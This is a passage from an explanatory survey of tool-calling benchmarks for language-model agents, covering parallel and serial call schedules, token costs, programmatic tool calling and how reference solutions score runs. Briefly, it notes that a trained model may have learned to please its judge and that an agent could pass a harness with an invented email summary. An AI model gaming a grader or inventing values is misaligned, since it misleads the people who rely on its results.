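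Running time is an equally poor guide to how calls were scheduled when the models differ. DeepSeek-R1 needed 6 steps and 343 seconds, while GLM-4.5 needed 35 steps and 218 seconds. Ranking the models by cost gives yet another order. GPT-4o was much faster than GLM-4.5 but cost about 6.2 cents per task, compared with 1.1 cents for GLM-4.5, because of its high price per token.

The token counts are harder to interpret. GLM-4.5 used 12,600 input tokens over 35 steps, or 360 per step, which is far too few to resend the conversation each time. Xu and colleagues probably counted each piece of text only once, so their figures leave out most of the input tokens that extra steps add.

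### One model, two schedules

A fair test of call order varies the schedule while keeping the model the same. Xu and colleagues did this with four models on the harder tasks. Sequential calls raised DeepSeek-R1's time from 362 to 424 seconds and its tokens from 11,600 to 12,600, as expected from the arithmetic. But they also raised GLM-4.5's completion rate from 63.1% to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues think the extra reasoning between calls helps a model notice dependencies and so avoid errors that would spread to later calls.

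It is strange that GLM-4.5 shows this effect, because it already made almost all its calls in sequence in the main experiment, so imposing a sequential schedule should have changed little. The explanation is more convincing for QwQ-32B, which often issued calls simultaneously even when one needed another's result. A correctness score should count that as a mistake about dependencies, but the mistake is not evidence against issuing independent calls together.

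*Gaia2* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 each ran once with one call per step and once with parallel calls. On the benchmark's "Execution" tasks, parallel calls saved GPT-5 an average of 435 seconds and 5,109 tokens at a low reasoning setting. Success rates barely changed, as expected if the schedule of independent calls affects only time and cost. Parallel calls didn't remove the main difficulty of tasks that depend on timing, and *Gaia2* attributes the remaining failures mostly to the models' reasoning and planning.

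### Training a small model to do both

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve scheduling through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training favours the higher-scoring attempts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 100 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each attempt on whether it completed the task and how much it called tools in parallel.

On the harder test tasks, the completion rate rose from 26.8% to 33.1%, while average time fell 14%, from 42.0 to 36.1 seconds. Developers can therefore sometimes improve both speed and completion.

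These gains may not have come from better scheduling, since the number of steps fell only from 2.4 to 2.1. The score for choosing suitable tools rose by 16 points, which could explain the higher completion rate. The model also wrote less than half as much text, which could explain the shorter time. The same judge supplied both the training scores and the final grades, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

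### Results that arrive late

In most benchmarks, the agent gets each result before it has to act again. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) delays the results and gives the agent other work in the meantime. Each of its 712 test items combines two or three separate tasks adapted from NESTFUL and the third version of BFCL.

One item asks the agent to compare two files and rename one, to turn a list of numbers into text and tidy the result, and to look up a social media user and comment on one of their posts. Suppose the agent starts with the list. The harness returns a message that the result isn't ready, so the agent makes a call for the file task. When the text arrives, the agent can tidy it. Tools can have different delays, so results may arrive in a different order from the calls.

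An agent may make only one call per response. The usual definition then counts none of its calls as parallel, because no step contains more than one. But several calls can still be in progress at once, which saves time in much the same way as making several calls in one step. A log that records only the number of calls per step would not show this overlap.

Shi and colleagues measure delays by the number of model responses rather than in seconds. If they used seconds, a slow model would get its results after fewer responses than a fast one. They score correctness separately from how well the agent uses the waiting time. They assess this use by recording the longest run of consecutive responses the agent spends on one task. If that run is short, the agent switches tasks often.

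Some small models switched between tasks often but still failed because they lost track of which results belonged to which task. Models also commonly continued a task before its results arrived. In the train example, an agent might invent the temperatures and book before it received the forecasts. When results are late, a scheduling decision can therefore lead to a wrong answer, so designers can't fully separate timing from correctness.

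GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had the highest score, completing every task in 38% of the items. It completed 67% of the individual tasks. If its successes were independent, it would complete all two or three tasks in about 36% of items, so the low score doesn't show that it was bad at handling several tasks together.

Longer delays made the benchmark harder for most models. When each result took two responses to arrive, ten of the twelve models did worse than in the main experiment, and GPT-4.1 fell to 26%. But Qwen-Max improved from 26% to 31%.

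### Counting calls and steps separately

In Kim and colleagues' benchmark of Korean government services, the reference solutions to the 145 tasks average 4.92 calls but only 3.32 steps, because 59% of the tasks include calls that an agent can issue together. Making one call at a time would add about 1.6 steps to the average task.

Tasks can rank differently by number of calls than by number of steps. Questions about local administration average more calls than legal questions (5.41 compared with 3.55) but need fewer steps (2.76 compared with 3.00) because far more of them allow parallel calls.

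Kim and colleagues rate the agent's calls separately from the outcome, and part of that rating depends on how many calls were unnecessary. If the agent makes *N* calls, of which *D* are needless duplicates, and the reference solution has *R*, the formula is:

efficiency = ½ × [(1 − *D*/*N*) + *R*/*N*]

For the train request, *R* is 3. An agent that makes four calls, one of them a duplicate forecast, scores ½ × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75. If its fourth call is a flight lookup instead, it scores 0.88, because the call is unnecessary but not a duplicate.

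Each task also has a limit on the total number of calls, and an agent that exceeds it gets an efficiency score of zero. The limit averages 2.45 times the number of calls in the reference solution. At that ratio, the limit for the train request would be seven calls.

The formula doesn't include the number of steps. An agent that makes the three necessary calls one at a time has an efficiency of 1, the same as an agent that requests both forecasts together. The benchmark therefore penalises extra calls but not extra steps, even though its designers know the fewest steps each reference solution needs.

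The separate ratings show differences that a success rate alone would not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 47% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 37% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 scored higher for its calls, 0.59 to 0.43, on a rating that averages efficiency with the share of reference calls the agent made.

But the rating covers only the tasks a model solves, so solving harder tasks can lower its average. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model on their full set of examples instead of a narrower one, it solved more tasks within four attempts, but its rating for calls fell from 0.41 to 0.35. They explain that the additional tasks it solved were longer, and that even correct runs on long tasks tend to include more surplus calls.

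### Calls per step and tokens in E-Bench

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting system. It checks the end state, so the order of calls doesn't affect the success rate. We can therefore compare success with the number of calls per step. The table covers six models on the 265 tasks that every model could attempt without triggering a content filter.

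| Model | Success (%) | Calls | Steps | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 71.5 | 60.0 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 64.7 | 59.0 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 48.6 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5 | 48.8 | 10.4 | 4.7 |

Grok-4.5 issued few calls per step but succeeded more often than GLM-5.2, which issued the most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro issued about as many calls per step as GPT-5.5 but succeeded half as often. A benchmark that gave credit only for parallel calling would rank these models incorrectly.

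The number of calls per step is much more strongly related to token use. Across all 323 tasks, Grok-4.5 averaged 2.06 calls per step and 1.12 million tokens per task, and Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.80 calls and 1.25 million tokens. Models that averaged at least four calls per step used an average of 0.44 million tokens per task. Zheng and colleagues conclude that weak parallel calling directly increases token use.

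That is plausible because resending text uses tokens, but a comparison across models can show only a correlation, because models also differ in how much they reason and how much data they request. Measuring how many of Grok-4.5's extra tokens come from its schedule would require running Grok-4.5 with different numbers of calls per step.

Using more tokens doesn't necessarily cost more, either. Grok-4.5 cost about 50 cents per task, compared with $1.79 for GPT-5.5, whose developer charges more per token.

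Zheng and colleagues also ran the same models with one extra tool, which lets the agent write a short program that calls the other tools. The program can loop through hundreds of songs or pass one result to the next call, so even a serial chain can fit in a single step. The average number of calls fell from 60 to 16, with each program counted as one call, and the number of steps fell from 15 to 10. Every model's success rate rose. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 69% to 81%, while its cost per task fell from $3.40 to $0.83.

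### TAE-Bench and the value of each call

A count of surplus calls can be wrong if it relies on a single reference solution, which may leave out useful calls. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with TAE-Bench, released in November 2026. The benchmark has 191 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, and the team tested 27 models on all of them.

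Each task has an evidence graph. Its nodes are facts, intermediate results and required states of the system, and its arrows show which nodes support others. To build the graphs, three experts solved each task independently, then reviewers combined and checked the experts' evidence. A dependency graph, by contrast, has calls as its nodes. In a task about expense claims, an agent might get the total on a receipt by looking at the image, running text recognition or writing a script. These different calls all provide the same evidence.

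A call counts as effective if it provides evidence the agent didn't already have, or if it prepares for a later call that does. The effective interaction rate is the share of calls in a successful run that are effective. For the train request, the evidence could be the two forecasts and the completed booking. An agent that also looked up a flight would score 3/4, or 75%. An agent that made only the three necessary calls, one at a time, would still score 100%, so the benchmark reports the number of calls per model response separately.

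On the 148 tasks that follow set procedures, three OpenAI models had the same success rate, 93.2%, but worked differently.

| Model | Calls | Calls per response | Tokens | Effective calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.7 | 0.93 | 331,000 | 81.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.9 | 1.09 | 282,000 | 79.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 18.6 | 2.07 | 224,000 | 72.1 |

Terra made the most calls and had the lowest share of effective ones, yet it used the fewest tokens. For a developer who pays by the token, making a few unnecessary calls in a shared step can cost less than making only the necessary calls one at a time. (The figure for Astra is below 1 because some responses contain no calls.)

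The results within each model are similar. When Liu and colleagues predicted the tokens used on each task from either the number of responses or the number of calls, responses were the better predictor for all 27 models, explaining a median of 93.5% of the variation, compared with 79.0% for calls. In the typical model, doubling the number of responses went with roughly three times as many tokens. Resending a conversation of fixed length would only double them, so growing conversations probably account for part of the remaining increase. Harder tasks may also need both more responses and longer ones.

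The remaining 43 tasks require the agent to work out a strategy, such as how to identify which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. In successful runs on these tasks, the median model made 1.04 calls per response, compared with 1.31 on the procedural tasks. Parallel calls help less when each result determines the next question.

In one task, the agent has to audit 32 receipts. Four models succeeded:

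| Model | Calls | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

Sol made fewer calls by combining the receipts into four sheets, while Terra used fewer responses by issuing 32 text-recognition calls in just two. Terra's method is faster only if the harness runs those calls simultaneously, and you can't tell whether it does from the number of calls per response.

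DeepSeek already issued its text-recognition calls four at a time, over eight responses. Issuing 16 per response would have reduced its total only from 58 responses to 52, removing just six of its 49 extra responses compared with Terra. Liu and colleagues propose testing the same model on the same tasks while varying both how it groups the material and how many calls it may make per response.

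## Does a task have one correct pattern of calls?

Four models audited the same 32 receipts correctly in TAE-Bench, using 14, 50, 73 and 85 calls. If the designers had recorded one of those runs as the reference solution, the task's expected number and pattern of calls would have depended on which run they chose.

A label such as "serial" describes a task only if every good solution has that pattern. Otherwise, it describes the solution the designers wrote down. Some tasks force one pattern. For example, if a booking tool accepts only a random code that a search tool issues, every agent has to search before it books. Many ordinary requests allow more than one pattern. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on geographic data, measures how closely an agent's calls follow a reference solution, but its main score depends on the output. It argues that a task has many equally valid solutions,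 which differ in the order of independent steps and in the choice among interchangeable operations. Comparing an agent's calls with a reference properly would require a rule for when two solutions are equivalent, which *GISAgentBench* leaves to future work.

### How good solutions can differ

The simplest difference is in which tools the agent uses. If it has two weather services, it can use either for the train to Oslo or Rome, and the pattern stays the same. But if one of them accepts only coordinates, an agent that chooses it has to look up both cities' coordinates first, which adds two calls and lengthens the dependent chain.

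The pattern of calls also depends on what the tools accept. If a weather tool accepts a list of cities, one call returns both forecasts, and the mixed task becomes a serial one. Even with the same tools, the number of calls can depend on the arguments an agent chooses. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the example of a `limit` parameter, which can vary between equally valid runs. An agent that needs 50 search results might request them all in one call or ten at a time in five calls.

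A careful agent may add a call to check whether an earlier one worked. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes a call that takes effect but whose reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the train booking times out, repeating the call could buy a second ticket, and giving up could leave the customer without one. The agent should look up the customer's tickets first, unless the booking tool recognises and ignores repeated requests, in which case it can safely try again. The right pattern therefore depends on what the tool guarantees. Wang kept the tasks, models and failures the same and changed only the interface. Across three models, interfaces with protections of this kind reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

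An agent can sometimes supply a dependent value itself. It could guess that Rome is warmer than Oslo and book Rome without checking. It would usually be right, but few customers would call a guess a good solution. A model can also know the value or work it out. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* gives a task that asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then for the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. The model works out the circumference, about 43.98, and writes both calls before either has run. The tools in that experiment only repeat their arguments, so the model had to supply the circumference anyway. On other tasks, models named the three most populous countries without making the lookups.

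Finally, the next call can depend on the result of an earlier one. Suppose the user asks the agent to book a train to Rome, or the cheapest flight if the train is sold out. One booking call is enough if the train has a seat, but otherwise the agent makes a booking call that fails, searches for flights and then books one. The correct graph of calls for this request therefore depends on whether the train is sold out.

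| What changes in the Oslo or Rome request | Calls | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two forecasts, then a booking | Mixed, depth 2 |
| The weather tool needs coordinates | Two lookups, two forecasts, then a booking | Mixed, depth 3 |
| The weather tool accepts a list of cities | One forecast call, then a booking | Serial |
| The agent confirms the ticket afterwards | Two forecasts, a booking, then a ticket lookup | Mixed, depth 3 |
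| The agent guesses | One booking | Single |

A designer controls the list of tools and can remove the shortcuts. A blind guess doesn't make a label wrong, because the label only has to hold for good solutions. Extra checks, values the model can supply without a call, and branching requests are harder to deal with, because they can change the pattern of calls in a good run.

### Serial tasks that agents solved in parallel

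MCPAgentBench's scores offer a way to test its task labels. It has 20 daily serial tasks, each with two calls and four attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the right calls in 86.25% of attempts (69 of 80), but only 51.25% (41 of 80) also followed the reference schedule. So in 28 of the 69 attempts with the right calls, it didn't follow the reference schedule.

Liu and colleagues say that Claude "incorrectly applies parallel strategies" to these tasks. But if Claude issued both calls in the same step, it wrote the second before seeing the first one's result. If the second call was still correct, it apparently needed no value from the first, and the task has a parallel solution. Claude had four attempts at each task, so the 28 runs must come from at least seven of the 20 tasks. Claude did the same in 20 attempts at professional serial tasks, which must come from at least five more tasks.

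This is an inference from the scores, and there are three other ways to explain them.

The tasks may require calls to run in a certain order. For example, saving a file and then emailing it would fit the benchmark's loose definition of a serial task. The serial label would then be right, and Claude's schedule could fail in a real system that ran both calls at once. MCPAgentBench might not detect that failure, because each simulated tool runs on its own server and the email tool may be unable to check whether the file exists. Such a task would still test whether an agent respects an order, which is different from testing whether it can pass a value from one call to the next.

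Claude may also have supplied the missing values itself. Guessing alone can't explain most of its results on daily tasks. If Claude had been choosing between two equally likely values, it should have guessed wrong about as often as right, but only 11 of its 80 daily attempts failed for any reason. It failed 33 times on professional tasks, so more bad guesses are possible there. Neither figure rules out that Claude already knew some values, such as the airport code for a large city.

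Some of the second calls may have been wrong even though the harness accepted them. When a tool's arguments could reasonably vary, the harness checks only the tool's name. If a task is to look up the news and email a summary, an agent could make both calls at once with an invented summary and still pass. The email would in fact depend on the result of the news lookup, and the score for correct calls would be too high.

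The published scores don't show which of these explanations is right. The harness checks arguments by default, and seven of the eleven models had at least some daily serial runs with the right calls on the wrong schedule, so several of the "serial" tasks probably contain no data dependency. The benchmark's code is public and includes a solution for each task, so one could test this by trying to write each second call in the 40 serial tasks from the user's request alone. Where that is possible and the order of the calls doesn't affect the outcome, Claude was marked down for using the better schedule.

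### Programs that call tools

Everything so far assumes that a model requests tools directly. In programmatic tool calling, which some developers call "code mode", it writes a short program that calls them. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes programs that run several tools at once, repeat or skip calls depending on what comes back, and store those results without passing each one to the model. For the train request, the model could write:

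```
oslo = forecast("Oslo")
rome = forecast("Rome")
if rome > oslo:
    book_train("Rome")
else:
    book_train("Oslo")
```

The program makes three tool calls, and the booking still depends on both forecasts. But the model responds only once before the program books the ticket, so a task that needed at least two steps now needs one. A harness that counted only the model's own requests would record one call, to the tool that runs programs, so the mixed task would look like a single-call task.

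The more data the calls return, the more a program can reduce what the model has to read. In an example from Anthropic, one script runs 20 lookups and returns only the employees who exceeded their limits, which cuts the model's reading from hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines. A program can also make more calls than some models can issue at once. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* found that Claude Sonnet 5 could issue 70 ordinary calls at once without missing any, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a program, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 with ordinary calls, so not every model has the same limit.

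A program can include two dependent calls only if code can handle the step between them. Code can compare two temperatures, but if the user asks to book whichever hotel has the more convincing reviews, the model has to read the reviews before the agent can book. Two tasks with the same dependency graph can therefore need different numbers of steps once the agent can write programs. OpenAI advises developers to use programs when the sequence of operations is predictable, and direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment from the model.

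### The same tasks with and without programs

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran three open models on the same 119 task instances, both with ordinary calls and with programs. The tasks included chains of lookups, calculations over logs and invoices, and conditional actions. Rai also varied how much detail the tool descriptions gave about outputs. One version identified a tool's output only as a dictionary or a list, while the other named the fields and their types.

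| Model | Success, ordinary calls (%) | Success, programs, outputs not described (%) | Success, programs, outputs described (%) | Tokens, ordinary calls | Tokens, programs, outputs described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 16.0 | 55.5 | 74,608 | 7,553 |

With full descriptions, all three models did better with programs than with ordinary calls, though Gemma's gain was small enough to be chance. Without full descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did far worse with programs. An agent that makes one call at a time can look at each result before it writes the next call, but an agent writing a program has to know in advance whether the temperature will be in a field called `temp` or `temperature`, or use an extra run to find out. So whether a chain fits in one step can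 depend on the tool's documentation.

The program version also saved tokens because the models searched for the tools they needed, whereas with ordinary calls they received the descriptions of all 42 at every step. Rai's 119 instances come from only 21 templates, and the simulated tools respond instantly.

E-Bench is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because its designers added a tool for running programs and changed nothing else. Programs reduced the number of calls and also changed what that number indicated. Zheng and colleagues compared the number of calls with the success rate across 33 combinations of model and product. With ordinary calls, combinations that made more calls tended to succeed more often (a correlation of +0.57), and a low count often meant that the agent had acted too early. With programs, the correlation became −0.36, because a low count could mean that one program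 had replaced dozens of calls.

The models didn't always write programs when they could. On the tasks where a model never wrote one, its success rate and number of calls were almost the same in both versions. These were mostly easy tasks that needed few calls. An agent can therefore choose different interfaces for different tasks in the same benchmark.

Writing calls as a program also affects whether a run fits within a benchmark's step limit. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) generated training runs with ordinary calls and with Python programs, then filtered them. Among the rejected runs, 25.76% of those with ordinary calls had run out of steps, compared with 0.02% of those with programs. The ordinary format allowed only one call per step, so the gap would probably be smaller for agents that can make several calls in one step.

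A benchmark can handle programs by recording the tool calls inside them. Its dependency graphs can still be used, but its step counts no longer apply, and a score for following a reference schedule must be redefined.

### Giving each task a unique solution

Designers can edit tasks to remove alternative solutions. Liu and colleagues edited MCPAgentBench's tasks until each had a "unique solution", which allows a simple program to score every run. This makes the tasks less realistic, because people often make requests that allow several good answers. Editors can also only rule out the alternatives they think of, and every distractor in the tool list could allow another. Claude's serial runs suggest a further weakness, which is that a task with only one correct set of calls can still have more than one correct schedule.

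Making the dependent values impossible to guess would help with the schedule. In FuncBenchGen, every value is a random three-digit number, so an agent that writes a dependent call early will almost certainly get it wrong. A designer could do something similar for the train by having the forecast tool return a random code that the booking tool requires. But no real railway would ask for a weather code, and each such addition would make the task less natural.

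### Accepting more than one solution

Listing every accepted solution leaves the task unchanged. The list for the train request has three schedules, because the agent can get the Oslo forecast first, the Rome forecast first, or both together. With four independent forecasts there are 75 schedules, and with ten there are more than 102 million. Nobody can write a list that long by hand, so the scoring software has to generate the schedules from the dependencies between calls, as C3-Bench does. Substitute tools multiply the possibilities again, and a person has to identify which tools are interchangeable. If each of the three calls in the train request could use either of two tools, the designer would need to accept eight sets of calls.

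A benchmark can avoid the list by ignoring the order of calls. *M^3-Bench* (2025) pairs each of the agent's calls with a reference call that uses the same tool and has similar arguments, whichever step it occurs in. An agent that makes a bad call and later corrects it can still get a match. However, an agent that uses a different weather service gets no match for its forecast calls, because the method never pairs calls to different tools. The method would also match all three calls of an agent that booked Rome first and checked the forecasts afterwards.

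Comparing dependency graphs instead of sets of calls should catch that agent, but a log of ordinary calls doesn't record which calls depended on which. It shows that the agent passed "Rome" to the booking tool, but not whether the agent chose Rome by comparing the forecasts or had already settled on it. Software can check that the forecasts came before the booking, which is necessary for a real dependency but doesn't prove one. If the agent writes a plan or a program, the dependencies are at least partly visible in the text.

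### Scoring without a fixed path

Some designers don't require a run to match a reference path. *TIER* (2026) trains models with a reward that checks whether the tool names are valid, the arguments fit the schemas, every call runs and the final answer is correct. It uses no reference calls, so two valid runs earn the same reward whatever their length, order or choice of equivalent tools. The drawback is that a run with 20 needless lookups earns as much as one with none. The method also needs an answer that software can check.

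*EnvFactory* combines the two kinds of evidence. Its training reward is:

*R* = *αR*ₜᵣₐⱼ + (1 − *α*)*R*ₛₜₐₜₑ − *γP*

*R*ₜᵣₐⱼ measures how well the calls match the reference, *R*ₛₜₐₜₑ measures whether the final databases match, and *P* is a penalty for long runs. The weight *α* sets how much matching the reference calls counts, and *γ* sets how much the penalty counts. If *α* is ½ and an agent reaches the right state by a route that matches half of the reference, it earns ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75 before any penalty, while an agent that copied the reference earns 1. The agent with the unusual solution still loses reward, but less than it would if only the calls were scored.

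A language model can judge the run instead, as GPT-4 did for HuggingGPT's branching plans. In *CIPO* (2026), the judge sees the request, the reference calls, the agent's calls and its answer, and is told to treat the reference as one possible solution. It accepts equivalent tools and valid changes of order. For tasks with more than five reference tools, it can also accept a run that covers only the main stages, and the main success rate counts these partial results as successes. A judge this lenient may credit unfinished work as well as unusual solutions.

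Judges are also inconsistent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) ran LiveMCPBench, which uses a model as its judge, 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The judge caused only part of this spread, since the agent attempted the tasks afresh each time, but the judging software also wrote new grading criteria for every task on every run.

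Fixed rules also produce scoring errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 verdicts from four benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 92 of them. They disagreed with 30.5% of the verdicts from LiveMCPBench and 20% of those from BFCL, which scores with fixed rules. One cause the paper names is "trajectory lock-in", where the scoring ties an agent to one recorded path. The paper doesn't count how many of the 92 disagreements this caused, so we can't tell how many would disappear if benchmarks accepted every valid pattern.

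### Labelling only what every solution needs

A designer can keep the labels but record only the dependencies that every good solution must have, given the available tools, rather than all the dependencies in one reference solution. The train request would then be labelled "no booking before both temperatures are known". An agent could get the temperatures from one call or two, in either order, and could add a check afterwards without contradicting the label.

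Finding that minimum takes more work than writing one solution, because the designer has to look for shortcuts through every tool in the list, and has to repeat the search when the tools change. The minimum may also differ between models, for example if one can supply an airport code without a tool call and another has to look it up.

A task may not have a single smallest graph. In the audit of 32 receipts, one model made the fewest calls and a different model needed the fewest responses. A label could list the fewest known calls and the fewest known responses, but the two numbers would come from different solutions, and a new model might lower either one.

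## Do the categories rank tasks by difficulty?

In MCPAgentBench, average scores are highest for single tasks, followed by parallel, serial and mixed tasks. But the differences may partly reflect the number of calls, since mixed tasks usually need more calls than single ones and each extra call is another chance to make a mistake. The pattern itself makes tasks harder only if scores still differ when the number of calls is the same.

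### What extra calls would do on their own

If each call succeeds independently with probability *p*, a task with *n* calls succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even when *p* is 99%, the probability of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of calculation a useful null model but not a confirmed law.

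MCPAgentBench's single tasks give an estimate of *p*. The eleven models averaged 90.5% on daily tasks and 85.2% on professional ones. Two calls should therefore both succeed about 82% of the time on daily tasks and 73% on professional ones. The table compares this baseline with the Task Finish Score, which ignores the order of calls. The multi-tool rows assume three calls per task, slightly fewer than the overall scores imply.

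| Tasks | Calls | Baseline (%) | Observed (%) | Success per call implied by the observed score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, parallel | 2 | 82 | 75 | 86 |
| Daily, serial | 2 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
| Daily, multi-tool | 3 | 74 | 49 | 79 |
| Professional, parallel | 2 | 73 | 62 | 79 |
| Professional, serial | 2 | 73 | 49 | 70 |
| Professional, multi-tool | 3 | 62 | 35 | 70 |

Every category scores below the baseline, and serial tasks fall further below it than parallel tasks do. Professional multi-tool tasks score much lower than professional serial tasks, but the implied success per call (last column) is the same for both. The third call alone could therefore explain the lower score.

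### Why scores miss the baseline

The shortfall has several possible causes. An agent has to notice that a request needs two calls, which single tasks barely test. The score also requires the agent to make exactly the reference calls, and a longer run gives it more chances to add an unnecessary one.

The tasks also differ in more than their pattern. Serial scores are 20 points lower in the professional domain than in the daily domain, which is more than the gap between parallel and serial scores in either domain (6 and 14 points). Harder tools or arguments could therefore account for the entire gap between parallel and serial scores.

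Under this score, a single wrong call fails the whole task, whether the task is parallel or serial. Serial tasks therefore can't score lower just because a wrong first result spoils the second call, which is a common explanation. If the serial pattern itself lowers scores, it must do so in another way, for example by making the second call harder even when the first was right. *RecToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation tools, reports a similar problem. Several small models produced valid calls on its serial tasks but still failed to complete them, which the paper attributes to trouble carrying information from one step to the next.

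Scores on other benchmarks are well above the baseline. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on conversations modelled on real user logs. The 16 models in their main results averaged 56% on single tasks, so the baseline for tasks with two or more calls is at most 32%. The same models averaged 49% on parallel tasks.

This probably happens because the calls in a task tend to succeed or fail together. The requests often leave out details that the user mentioned earlier, so a model's interpretation of the request may make every call right or every call wrong. The baseline treats each call as a separate chance to fail, when the calls together are closer to a single chance.

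Repetition has a similar effect. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, 14 models making ordinary calls averaged 96% on sets of 7 to 48 independent calls, but only 88% on chains of 2 to 20. About two thirds of the chains had fewer than six calls, so the tasks with more calls were generally easier. Looking up the populations of 48 countries takes one decision and a lot of copying. (The chains had an extra difficulty, since the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves.)

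The error rate can also change during a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the same baseline, then reports that models' accuracy varies over long tasks and that they may correct their own mistakes. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) challenges the formula's pessimism with a 196-step transcript in which a model runs the MD5 checksum algorithm through dependent tool calls. A model would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time to have an even chance of completing all 196 without an error. The experiment repeats the arithmetic and compares the answers to make each step more reliable.

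### Twenty tasks are too few

Even if the tasks were otherwise comparable, MCPAgentBench has too few of them to rank parallel and serial tasks. Each of these categories has 20 tasks per domain. If an agent solves 70% of them, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of tasks, is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

That is 10 percentage points for one category and about 14 for the difference between two categories. The observed gaps are 6 points on daily tasks and 14 on professional ones.

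Liu and colleagues ran every task four times with each of the eleven models, making 880 attempts per category in each domain. This removes much of the luck in individual runs, but each category still has only 20 tasks per domain. If the tasks' average success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for the category is 30/√20, or about 7 points, however many models are tested.

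All eleven models did better on professional parallel tasks than on professional serial ones. This is also weaker evidence of a difference in difficulty than it may seem, because the models all attempted the same tasks, and a few awkward serial ones could have lowered every model's score.

Even among daily tasks, the order of difficulty varies by model. GLM-4.6, GPT-5 and o4-mini all did better on serial tasks than on parallel ones. Serial tasks were the easiest for GLM-4.6, which solved 92.5% of them, compared with 87.5% of the single tasks and 77.5% of the parallel ones. Qwen3-235B Thinking, by contrast, scored 80% on parallel tasks and 40% on serial ones. Excluding it would shrink the average gap between parallel and serial daily tasks from 5.8 points to 2.4.

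Yu and colleagues' results have the same problem. All 16 models in the main results did best on parallel tasks, but five did better on mixed tasks than on serial ones. Judging by the scores, their benchmark seems to have only 16 serial tasks, as does C3-Bench, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author. At a success rate of 25%, the standard error on 16 tasks is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap between mixed and serial scores for any of the five models.

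### TRAJECT-Bench: thousands of parallel and serial tasks

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *TRAJECT-Bench*, which has 1,228 tools from the RapidAPI marketplace in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. They ran each tool to check that it worked, rewrote unclear descriptions and removed tools that did the same job as another. The tasks need from three to more than ten tools.

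For parallel tasks, a language model wrote each set of independent calls, with all their arguments, from a description of a common kind of task. Each set has a simple request, which states directly what the user wants, and a hard one, which only hints at it. For example, a user might ask for "hotels with good record" instead of asking the agent to sort hotels by review score. There are 2,000 requests of each kind.

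He and colleagues found that language models were bad at inventing long chains, so they built a tool graph, as TaskBench's designers did, and had people use it to design chains by hand, specifying which result goes into which argument. A language model then filled in the details and wrote about five requests for each chain. The resulting 1,870 serial requests are all chains without branches. This sample is far larger than MCPAgentBench's, though requests built from the same chain aren't fully independent.

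In the main test, the model receives the request and every tool in its domain, then writes all the calls at once. If a call needs an earlier result, the model writes a placeholder. He and colleagues use five main measures:

- Exact match is the share of tasks in which the model chose exactly the reference tools. It ignores the arguments.
- Inclusion is the proportion of the reference tools that the model chose.
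- Usage measures whether the arguments match the reference.
- Trajectory satisfaction is a language model's rating of how well the calls would satisfy the request, for cases with no reference solution.
- Accuracy is the share of final answers that a language model judges to match the reference answer.

The table shows exact match and accuracy as percentages.

| Model | Exact match: parallel, simple | Exact match: serial | Exact match: parallel, hard | Accuracy: parallel, simple | Accuracy: serial |
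|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 80.7 | 44.2 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Claude 4 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 44.5 | 90.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 89.8 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek | 83.3 | 82.5 | 43.9 | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| o4-mini | 82.3 | 78.9 | 37.6 | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 69.3 | 15.5 | 83.4 | 67.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 90.2 | 83.3 |
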